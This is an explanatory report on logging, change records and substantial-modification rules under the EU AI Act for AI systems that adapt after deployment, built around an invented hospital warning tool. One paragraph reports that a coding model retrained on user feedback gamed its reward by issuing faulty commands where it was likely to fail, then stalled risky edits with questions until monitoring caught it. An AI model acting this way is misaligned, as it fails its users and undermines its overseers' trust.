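# Record-keeping rules for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

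## How deployed systems change and which records the law asks for

Record-keeping rules require the people who make and use AI systems to write down enough for someone else to check those systems later. In *AI Act*, its overview of the European Union's main law on the subject, the European Commission says one reason for the law is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or a person claiming a public benefit was treated unfairly. Most of these rules were developed for products that an assessor examines once and that don't change afterward. But many AI systems keep learning from the people who use them, get new versions every few months, or consult data that changes daily. The same input can then get different answers in March and June, and anyone who wants to explain the March answer has to know what the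 system was like in March.

### An invented case

A hypothetical hospital uses a warning tool that reads patients' vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and scores each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 1. The tool raises an alert when a score reaches 0.70. Every night it refits itself by recalculating its parameters (the numbers that set how much each reading counts) from what happened to the hospital's own patients.

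On 3 March a patient scores 0.68 and no alert goes out. On 3 June the same readings score 0.74, which would have triggered an alert. In November the hospital receives a complaint about the March case.

By November, the tool has refitted itself more than 240 times since it produced the score at issue. Running the March readings through the November version would not show how the tool reached that score. To explain the 0.68, an investigator needs the system state of 3 March, meaning the parameters, thresholds, stored memory, retrieved data and settings that together determined how the tool responded.

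### How behaviour changes

The nightly refit makes the hospital's tool an adaptive system, one whose behaviour changes through its own learning while it is in use. A locked system changes only when its maker releases a new version. Epic, an American health-records company, sells a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a regression formula with fixed coefficients. Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, is a collection of decision trees. A hospital that moved from version 1 to version 2 can record the change with one date and two version numbers, which makes this one of the simplest cases for record-keeping.

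Version 2 trains on local data, so two hospitals can both run it and have different parameters. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that hundreds of US hospitals have implemented it, and tests it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who goes on to have the condition above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The results show that performance can differ considerably under one product name, but they do not isolate the effect of local training, because differences between the hospitals' patients may account for some of the spread. A device can also adjust to a single patient, by taking the wearer's usual heart rate as its baseline, so the systems at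 two beds on one ward can differ.

Periodic retraining replaces a model's parameters on a schedule. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out a retraining protocol for a laboratory tool that screens *Klebsiella* bacteria for resistance to carbapenem antibiotics. The protocol calls for retraining every six months, and immediately if any of four performance measures falls below its target. A retrained model replaces the current one only if it performs at least as well on recent data held out from its training. Each version carries a note of the period its training data came from, so a laboratory can trace the version's performance back to that data.

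Some systems outside medicine change much faster. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into a reward signal, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the result against its test suites and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. If the cycle ran without a break, Cursor could deploy about 440 versions between 3 March and 3 June.

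Composer's weights don't change between versions, so one could call this very fast retraining and reserve "learning during use" for systems that update with every case. For record-keeping purposes, however, it is learning during use because nobody decides beforehand what the model will learn. When the training process discarded examples in which Composer had issued a faulty command, Composer learned to issue faulty commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, since these were never penalized. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking the user questions. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's staff caught that habit through monitoring and changed the reward. A record stating only that the company had retrained the model on user feedback would have been accurate but would have omitted both episodes.

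The invented hospital tool changes at a speed between these two and is meant to be a hard case. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, recommends that hospitals update models under version control, fix the validation in advance, and document each change. It advises against unsupervised retraining at the bedside.

A system's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. A face recognition system compares a camera image with a database of known faces, so adding a face to the database can produce a match for an image that had none the day before. For remote biometric identification, the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be able to log the reference database against which it checked the input. Chat assistants that keep notes on a user between sessions, or look up documents before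 they answer, raise the same difficulty, because the notes and documents can change while the assistant's version number stays the same.

### Drift: a fixed system in a changing world

Drift is something else. Here the system stays exactly as it was, and its performance shifts because patients, staff habits or diseases have changed.

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates at triage how likely each child is to need a bed. They used data from 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. To measure drift and the effect of retraining, they simulated five years of use on this data, once with a model that never changed and once with each of nine retraining schedules, from weekly to every three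 years.

The unchanged model still ranked children fairly well, with its AUROC slipping from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened much more. The team added up each day's probabilities to forecast the number of beds needed (three children at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 make 1.2 beds) and compared the forecast with actual admissions. The unchanged model was off by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, in a half-year when the department admitted some 35 to 40 children a day. The model retrained weekly was off by about 1.8 beds a day in 2024. Retraining every three years gave the same average AUROC as retraining every week, 0.843, but more than twice the error in beds, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the problem.

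How much of a model must change to correct for drift depends on the kind of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, an analysis of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the predictors keep their relative weights, so re-estimating the baseline risk corrects the model. If the weights change, the drift is structural and the whole model needs re-estimating. Many single risk factors in the Silesian data changed their association with death over the decade, but the fitted model showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out. A record of a correction for level drift could be very short, giving the old baseline value, the new one and the evidence for the change.

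Drift is a common reason for changing a deployed system, and it doesn't follow a schedule. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracks three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023 under a procedure that updated a model when monitoring showed that its calibration had slipped. The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. For mortality and pneumonia, the updates stabilized calibration but did not restore accuracy.

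### What it means for a score to change its meaning

People who say that a system's "interpretation" has changed may mean either of two things. One is that the same input now falls into a different class. The hospital's patient went from no alert to alert because the refit raised the score from 0.68 to above the alert threshold of 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would also have triggered an alert, even with the score still at 0.68.

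The same output also now corresponds to a different risk. After 2022, the unchanged Perth model increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated most likely to need a bed. A high score in 2024 therefore meant a higher chance of admission than the same score had in 2019.

When conditions change, a fixed model keeps giving the same score for the same readings, even though the risk that score represents has changed. A model that refits well changes its scores to keep their meaning constant, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.74 does not prove a fault. Both scores were right on their dates if 68 of every 100 patients with those readings deteriorated in the winter and 74 of every 100 in the spring, perhaps because the hospital had begun to admit sicker people. If the true figure was 74 all along, the March score was too low and the patient missed a warning that a better-fitted tool would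 have raised. It is also possible that the March score was right and a later refit on faulty data pushed the score up. Only records made at the time can show which of these happened.

### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, as amended in 2026, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (text from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Because adaptiveness is optional in this definition, locked and adaptive systems fall under the same rules.

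The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. In the invented case, a software company would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer. The patient is neither, and depends on the records that the company and the hospital have kept.

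The Act's heaviest duties, including logging, apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the EU's two regulations on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the laws require an outside body to assess the product. The hospital's warning tool would normally qualify as a medical device under Annex I. A tool that sorted emergency patients by urgency would also fall under Annex III, which lists emergency triage.

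Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether it meets the Act's requirements. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor; providers of the others assess their own systems. The assessment describes the system at one moment. The Act separates later changes that the provider planned in that first assessment from substantial modifications, which require a new one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar mechanism for medical products, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a maker carry out listed changes without a new application.

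### Three kinds of record

| Record | Question it answers | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | What did the provider design the system to do, and how did it test it? | Why alerts start at 0.70, how the nightly refit works, how well the tool did in trials |
| Log | What happened while the system ran? | The score of 0.68 on 3 March, if the log covers scores that raise no alert |
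| Change record | What changed in the system, when, why and with what test results? | The last refit before the score, the data behind it, and any check on the result |

Technical documentation is the file a provider keeps for the authorities. Annex IV of the Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the file to include the system's intended purpose, the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The file can help a reader judge, for example, whether 0.70 was a defensible threshold, but it can't show an individual patient's score.

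For that, an investigator needs the log, a record of events that the system writes automatically while it runs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to support this logging throughout their lifetime. A log entry shows that the tool gave 0.68 at a certain minute, but not necessarily which of several hundred nightly versions gave it.

The change record makes that link, and its place in the law is the least settled. The Act has no separate document under that name, but Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include parts of one. These are the system's version, how it relates to earlier versions and, where applicable, a detailed description of changes that the provider determined in advance. That wording suits a company that issues numbered releases. The provider of the hospital's tool could describe the refitting procedure once, as a change determined in advance, and the documentation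 would still contain nothing about the refit in the early hours of 3 March.

### When the duties begin

None of the Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the November of the complaint is November 2026, the Act did not yet require the hospital or its supplier to keep a log.

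According to the regulation's preamble, lawmakers postponed the date because technical standards and guidance were not ready, member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

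The Commission's proposal of November 2025 treated the two dates as the latest start dates and would have let the rules start earlier if standards and guidance were ready, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The final text has fixed dates. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026), the postponement is meant to prevent legal uncertainty. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) takes the view that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delay those demands without reducing them.

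A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, further units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design remains unchanged. The preamble does not mention systems that refit themselves. A supplier could argue that the design of the hospital's tool is the refitting procedure, which never changes, and that the new parameters each night are only its output. On that reading, a tool sold to a private hospital in July 2028 could keep refitting itself every night for years without coming under the logging duty.

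## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

If the supplier first sells the hospital's tool after August 2028, the logging duty applies, but the Act leaves the supplier to decide most of what the tool logs. Article 12 sets out what logs are for, but lists specific contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. The European standards that could specify the contents for other systems are still drafts.

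### Article 12

Paragraph 1, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider must therefore build a system that can keep a log. The recording has to be automatic. In a hospital, for example, notes that nurses type into patients' files don't count. The capability also has to last as long as the system does, so the provider can't remove it after the first months of use.

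Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The log must be able to capture any event whose recording serves at least one of three goals.

The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. "Presenting a risk" is a term from EU product safety law for products that could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for their intended use. The AI Act narrows it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A run of missed deteriorations on one ward could meet that test, but a single false alarm would not. Substantial modification matters more for adaptive systems, because it extends the log to changes in the system itself. Unless the nightly refits are recorded, nobody can tell from the log whether one went beyond what the supplier had planned.

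The second purpose is post-market monitoring, the provider's systematic review of experience with the system in use. Article 72 requires data on the system's performance over its lifetime for this review. The third purpose is monitoring by the deployer, in this case the hospital, which checks whether the tool works properly on its wards.

All of these purposes concern how the system behaves as a whole. They don't include explaining one output to the person it affected, so a supplier can't determine from Article 12 what it would need in order to answer the November complaint.

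### The minimum for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 3 is the only place where the Act lists log contents. It applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These must be able to record:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
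- the identity of the people who verified the result.

A lawyer for someone who was wrongly identified could use the records on this list to find out which image produced the match, which database the system searched and who confirmed the result. But the list does not include the version of the recognition software, the similarity score or the threshold above which the system declares a match, all of which can change from one use to the next.

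Paragraph 3 also requires the system to keep input data only for searches that produced a match. If the system fails to match a missing child to a photograph in the database, it does not have to keep the camera image. The hospital patient's complaint similarly concerns an alert that was never sent. Even if the Act extended its strictest list to medical tools, a score of 0.68, just below the alert threshold of 0.70, could go unrecorded.

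### Who keeps the logs and who may see them

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. That minimum is shorter than the time between the March case and the complaint. Both duties cover only logs "under their control". If the tool runs on the hospital's own servers, the hospital may have all the logs and the supplier none. If the supplier runs it as an online service, the reverse may be true.

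A mixed arrangement is harder to investigate. The hospital's record system might hold the alerts while the supplier's servers, which do the refitting, hold the history of the refits. An investigator would need both to connect the March score with a version of the tool. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that when a system spans several outside services, it may be that no single party holds the whole trace. The paper deals with AI agents, which reach a decision through a chain of model calls, document look-ups and actions in other software, but the problem arises wherever two companies each keep part of the log. Under Article 19(2), banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Mahale notes that those rules were not designed for tracing the cause of an AI system's output.

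Under Article 21(2), a provider that receives a reasoned request from a competent authority must give it access to the automatically generated logs, as far as the provider controls them. Article 74 separately gives market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. They can see the source code only on a reasoned request, and only after the documents and data have proved insufficient. In the September version of the paper, Mahale complains that providers choose how detailed the logs are that authorities have a right to see.

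### What the technical documentation adds

If the log contains too little detail, an authority can turn to the technical documentation that Article 11 requires and Annex IV lists. Point 2(c) of the annex requires a description of the system's architecture that explains how its software components "build on or feed into each other". For the hospital's tool, this could be a diagram showing that bedside monitors send readings to a scoring model, the model's score goes to a threshold check, and a separate program refits the model each night from the hospital's outcome data.

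The diagram would help an investigator understand what could have gone wrong on 3 March. It would not show whether one of the monitors had stopped sending data that evening, or which refit was in force. According to Mahale, the documentation describes how the components relate in general and the log records events, but neither has to show how the components related on a particular occasion.

Article 11 requires providers to keep the file up to date, so Mahale slightly overstates the case in also treating the architecture description as a duty that the provider completes before the system goes on sale. But an update mostly replaces one general description with a newer one, and the annex's description of planned changes is just as general.

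The post-market monitoring plan is part of the Annex IV documentation. The Commission has to adopt guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. If the template prescribes which performance data to collect, providers will have to make sure their systems record those data.

### The argument that the Act leaves log contents open

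Mahale's main claim is that the Act sets no minimum log content for any Annex III class except remote biometric identification. In the paper's example, credit scoring, logs must serve the purposes listed in Article 12(2), which concern the whole system, but the minimum content in Article 12(3) does not apply. The supplier of a lender's system could therefore log enough to monitor its performance and still be unable to show which document look-up or model call decided a disputed application. The Act does not define "traceability", a word that appears only once in its rules on high-risk documentation and record-keeping, in Article 12(2).

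The paper is about identifying which component of a system caused an outcome, whereas the hospital needs to know which version of one model did. The claim about log contents still applies to the hospital's case because it depends on the wording of Article 12, not on the kind of system. It also holds for tools that are high-risk under Annex I, since paragraph 3 does not cover them either.

EU product law often states aims and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, so an engineer would expect to find log contents in a standard and not in Article 12. Mahale checks this against the Commission's requests to the standards bodies. The first request, from May 2023, was based on the proposal for the Act. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with M/613, which is based on the adopted law. M/613 asks for a standard on record-keeping through logging, but its whole specification for that standard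 is two sentences long. The second refers the drafters back to the Act by providing that the specifications "shall comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

Mahale concedes that the same wording appears at five other points in the request, so the Commission did not single out logging for neglect. The committee that writes the standard can choose to make it more detailed than the request, but the circle shows that no binding text obliges it to. Under pressure to make the standard cheaper to follow, the committee could drop a list of what logs must contain and still be following its instructions.

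The second problem Mahale sees is that, for sixteen months, people can demand explanations and providers must investigate incidents, but the Act does not require anyone to have kept the logs. Lawmakers postponed the record duties by moving the dates for the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. According to Mahale, two related provisions lie outside those sections and have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on an Annex III system a right to an explanation from the deployer, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 73(6) requires a provider to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

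A deployer could answer that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the first of the postponed sections, so no system yet counts as high-risk for either provision. Mahale does not discuss that objection, and a court would have to settle it. The hospital's patient might gain nothing either way, because Article 86 does not cover a tool that is high-risk only as a medical device. It would help the patient only if the tool also sorted emergency patients by urgency, which would bring it under Annex III. Even if the ban on altering a system did apply, it would be poorly suited to a tool that refits itself overnight, because the ban covers what investigators do and the ordinary refit changes the evidence before any investigator arrives.

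### The draft European standard

Whether the standard will supply what the Act leaves out depends on its text. The draft, prEN 18229-1, is Part 1, on logging, of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, sent it out for comment in May 2026. The draft is on sale, and the online shop iTeh shows its opening pages for free, though Mahale regards the text as unknown, saying that drafts at this stage are not public.

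The draft fills one gap by defining an event as a change of state of any type, or a change in a particular set of circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. Under this definition, a nightly refit is clearly an event, and so is a refit that should have run but didn't. A missing alert could also be an event if someone had specified when to expect one. The patient's 0.68 would not qualify as a missing alert, because the tool followed its threshold.

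Under the definition, logs record events "according to pre-defined criteria" set by the provider, so a system does not have to log every event. The draft's examples include changes in sensor values, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. New model parameters and new thresholds are not among these examples, but the general phrase "changes of states of the AI system" is broad enough to cover them.

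The draft also describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. This is a stricter standard than the word "traceability" alone in the Act, and it makes good sense for a locked system. For example, a hospital using version 2 of a sepsis model should be able to show that it was not running an altered copy.

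The same test is hard to apply to the invented tool, because the parameters that the supplier placed on the market went out of use after the first night. Either every later version fails the test, or "version" has to mean the original model together with its approved refitting procedure. The first reading can't be the intention, since the Act allows for adaptive systems. On the second, the log must show that the procedure ran as designed but need not show the parameters it produced. The definition is also written for authorities and providers who want to check conformity, and it does not mention a deployer or a patient who wants to understand one result.

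Providers must then match their logging to the potential harm by choosing a level of traceability and assessing each hazardous situation against a table that sets extra requirements for certain features. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs for as long as it takes to identify and attribute the harm. The hospital's tool would fall under that rule because missing a patient's deterioration can be fatal, so the supplier might have to keep its March logs well beyond the six months in the Act.

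Two further clauses apply directly to systems that change. Clause 5.3.2 is about "continual reassessment of events to log", which suits a tool whose weak points may change as it refits. If the tool began to underrate one group of patients in May, a list of events drawn up in January might not capture the problem. Clause 5.5.4 deals with "events indicating potential substantial modifications", the part of Article 12's first purpose that matters most for these systems. Other clauses cover hazardous situations, post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. The contents list that DIN, the German standards institute, published for its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also lists a table summarising the events to log.

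The reply to Mahale is partly right. The draft gives providers categories of events and a method for choosing among them, which is far more than Article 12 or M/613 contains. But each provider still makes the choice based on its own risk assessment, so two providers of similar warning tools could follow the draft in good faith and keep different logs.

### The international standard it builds on

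Anyone who follows the European draft must also follow some or all of ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have developed together. Smith (2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one adapts it to the Act and contains the annex on which a presumption of conformity depends.

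ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, comes closer than any of the other texts to covering system state. It lists "status snapshots" of the system's condition at one moment among the things a log can include, and gives "model state" as an example. A log entry can also hold the input features and output values. An investigator who had a timestamp, the readings, the score and a snapshot of the model would have most of what the March case requires.

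The draft introduces both lists with "can", which in standards marks a possibility, while "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Its requirements are more general. The provider shall decide on the basis of risk which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. The system shall log relevant inputs or outputs often enough to manage the risk, as far as technically feasible. The clause on traceability recommends timestamps on log entries but does not require them.

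The listed events that should prompt a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, model drift and human intervention. Including drift is useful, but a successful refit would not trigger an entry for it. The list also covers the development of machine-learning models, logged for audit purposes, and a supplier could reasonably treat nightly refitting as development.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what each log entry must contain: error codes and messages, severity, the steps taken to handle the error, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Engineers need this information to find out why software crashed. It fits the March case poorly because nothing crashed. The tool read the patient's vital signs, produced a score and correctly compared it with the threshold. A component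 identifier would help if the supplier gave each night's model a new one, but a supplier could also use the same identifier for years.

The draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the provider's criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. If the hospital's supplier decided not to keep scores below 0.70, it would have to write down why, and an authority could challenge the reason. A patient could not easily challenge it, because the provider keeps the documentation for the authorities.

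### Where the two standards stand

Neither standard yet provides a presumption of conformity. The comment period for prEN 18229-1 ended on 20 August 2026, according to Mahale, and iTeh's catalogue lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. That is three months after the standardisation request, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027. If the standard is published on time, the duties for Annex III systems will begin six months later.

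The Commission needs part of those six months because, according to its *General FAQ*, it will review each finished standard for compatibility with the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. A shortcut that the standards bodies adopted in 2025 may save time before publication. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and comments from that stage are held for the next version. If the logging draft takes this route, someone who commented in August that "the version placed on the market" makes little sense for a tool that refits itself might not see a correction until a second edition.

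ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final draft stage, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, still listed it as under development in July. DIN's undated project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, numbers the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but gives the German version of the European adoption a final-draft prefix. The international standard seems to be finished or nearly finished, with European adoption still to come. The wording of the international standard may have changed since the 2025 draft.

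### What the hospital's tool would log

Leaving aside any limits that medical device law may impose, the supplier of the warning tool would have to work out what to log from the purposes in Article 12(2). The table lists what a careful supplier would log and how well the Act's text supports each item.

| Event or data | Why it matters | Support in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| An alert, with its time and score | The hospital can't monitor the tool without it | Strong |
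| Missing or implausible readings | They can hide a deteriorating patient | Strong |
| A fall in accuracy or calibration | The supplier has to track performance over time | Strong |
| A change to the 0.70 threshold | It may be a substantial modification | Strong |
| A refit that fails or goes beyond its planned limits | It may create a risk or be a substantial modification | Strong |
| An ordinary nightly refit, with its time and version number | It connects each score with a version | Good, but open to argument |
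| A score that raises no alert | It shows how narrowly the tool missed a patient | Open to argument |
| The readings behind each score | They allow someone to check or rerun the score | Optional |
| The full parameters after each refit | They preserve the version that gave the score | Optional |
| The patient data behind each refit | They show whether faulty data moved the scores | Optional |

Whether ordinary refits must be logged is open to argument, but the better view is that they must. A substantial modification is by definition unplanned, so a supplier that had planned its refits could say that a normal one can't result in a substantial modification and isn't a relevant event. But a log can't show that a refit stayed within the plan unless it records the refit and the result of some check on it. If the supplier recorded only the failures, the authority would have to trust that several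 hundred other refits had succeeded.

Scores below the threshold are a harder case. If 50 patients deteriorate in a month and the tool raised an alert for 40 of them, the alert log covers only those 40. Patient files will identify the other ten, but won't show whether the tool scored them at 0.68 or at 0.10. Those scores call for different remedies, because lowering the threshold to 0.65 would have caught the patients at 0.68, while a score of 0.10 suggests that the model missed the illness altogether. The supplier therefore has good reason to collect scores below the threshold for its post-market monitoring.

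Article 72 is a weaker reason to keep each patient's score. The supplier could store monthly totals, such as the number of patients who deteriorated after scoring between 0.60 and 0.70, and still learn that the threshold was too high. It could argue that this meets the purpose of Article 72 and protects patients' privacy better. But the log would no longer contain the individual score of 0.68, so it couldn't be used to answer the complaint.

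### Whether the log must contain the system state

The Act does not expressly require anyone to record the system state behind each output. Article 12 covers events, whereas a system's parameters persist between events. The Act comes closest with biometric identification systems, which must record which reference database they searched. That database is part of the system state, but if an operator adds and removes faces every day, the database's name will not show whose faces it held at the time of a search.

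A lawyer for the patient could still argue that the Act implies this duty. Traceability has to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and a log that can't identify the version in use is arguably not appropriate for a tool that ranks patients by their risk of dying and changes every night. The lawyer would have a fair chance of establishing that the log must include a version number or the date of the last refit, but a much smaller chance of establishing that the supplier must keep the parameters, since the log could serve all three purposes in Article 12(2) without them.

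Cost would be a weak defence in this case. If the tool is a regression with 30 parameters, a year of nightly versions comes to fewer than 11,000 numbers, which would fit in a small spreadsheet. Keeping every version of a large language model that its maker retrains every few hours would be a serious expense, and a rule covering both would have to allow for that.

A supplier could therefore comply with Article 12 yet be able to tell the hospital only that the tool was running the version from the early hours of 3 March, that the refit had passed its checks, and that the tool had since overwritten the parameters.

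## Planned change and substantial modification

The refit of 3 March changed a product that had already passed its conformity assessment. The AI Act requires a new assessment only when a change is a substantial modification. If every new version needed one, nobody could sell a tool that refits itself nightly, but without any such requirement a supplier could have one tool assessed and run another. Whether a change to a particular tool counts as substantial depends largely on what its supplier wrote down before the first sale.

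### The definition in Article 3(23)

In the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

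The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 and cover matters such as risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Because they include logging, an unplanned update that stopped the hospital's tool from recording events could be a substantial modification even if every score stayed the same.

The definition leaves open how strongly a change must affect compliance. Suppose the supplier has documented a minimum sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients for whom the tool raises an alert) of 82%. An unplanned update that lowers sensitivity from 85% to 84% keeps it above the minimum, so the supplier could say that compliance is unaffected. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, sets a lower threshold. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating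 system as an example. Under that wording, moving the tool to another operating system could require an assessment before anyone knows whether the scores have changed.

The non-binding *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, follows the recital. Its summary also applies the planning condition only to changes that may affect compliance, so a new purpose would always count as a substantial modification, even if planned. But under Article 3(23), a supplier that had planned and assessed an extension from adult wards to children's wards would not need a second assessment. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so the supplier has the better argument on both points.

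### The exception for systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4) has a separate rule for adaptive systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system "and its performance" are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recital adds that the assessment must have covered the changes. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits the nightly refit well.

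The more natural reading of the Act is that an adaptive system has to meet the detailed conditions in Article 43(4), even if the provider foresaw the refits. Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw, so a provider might argue that Article 43(4) is only a safe harbour. But everyone who sells a self-refitting tool foresees that its parameters will change, so if foresight were enough, those conditions would have no effect.

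Nobody can know in advance what parameters the tool will have on 3 March, but the supplier can set the update procedure and the limits on the result. Its plan might require the tool to refit each night on the last 24 months of ward data, allow changes to the 30 coefficients but not to the list of vital signs, and set a minimum sensitivity of 82%. If a new version fails the check, the previous one stays in use.

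Point 2(f) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires a supplier with such a plan to put on file a detailed description of the predetermined changes to the system and its performance, along with the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. In the example, those solutions are the nightly check and the return to the previous version. Under point 2(g), the signed test reports must also cover the predetermined changes. The refits haven't happened when the supplier first writes the file, so it would have to test the procedure on old data. The simulation of retraining schedules on emergency visits in Perth shows how a supplier could do that.

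### Feedback loops

A change can follow the procedure exactly and still go wrong, because the tool influences the data it learns from. Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must therefore eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also mitigate any feedback loops that remain.

In the hospital, the loop could start with good care. Suppose 74 of every 100 patients with certain readings would deteriorate without help. The tool scores them at 0.74, nurses respond to the alerts, and half of those 74 never deteriorate, so the hospital records only 37 deteriorations per 100. A tool that refitted itself only on these patients would lower the score to 0.37 and stop raising alerts, although the patients were as ill as before. With 24 months of data, the score would still fall, but more slowly.

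The later score of 0.37 is plainly a "biased output". It results from the original score of 0.74, which the supplier might argue was correct and therefore not biased. To control this feedback loop, the supplier has to know which patients in the training data had an alert and what staff did about it. A table of readings and outcomes would be enough to run the refit, but it wouldn't show why the scores are falling.

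### Where the test comes from

The idea that a modified product can become a new product is older than the AI Act. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 notice on how to apply EU product rules. Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank.

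Under the Blue Guide, a modified product may count as a new product if it meets three criteria. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment. The nature of the hazard must have changed or the level of risk must have risen. Someone must also make the product available or, where applicable, put it into service. For example, if a factory fits a faster motor to a press and sells the press, it may count as a new product because the motor makes an injury more likely.

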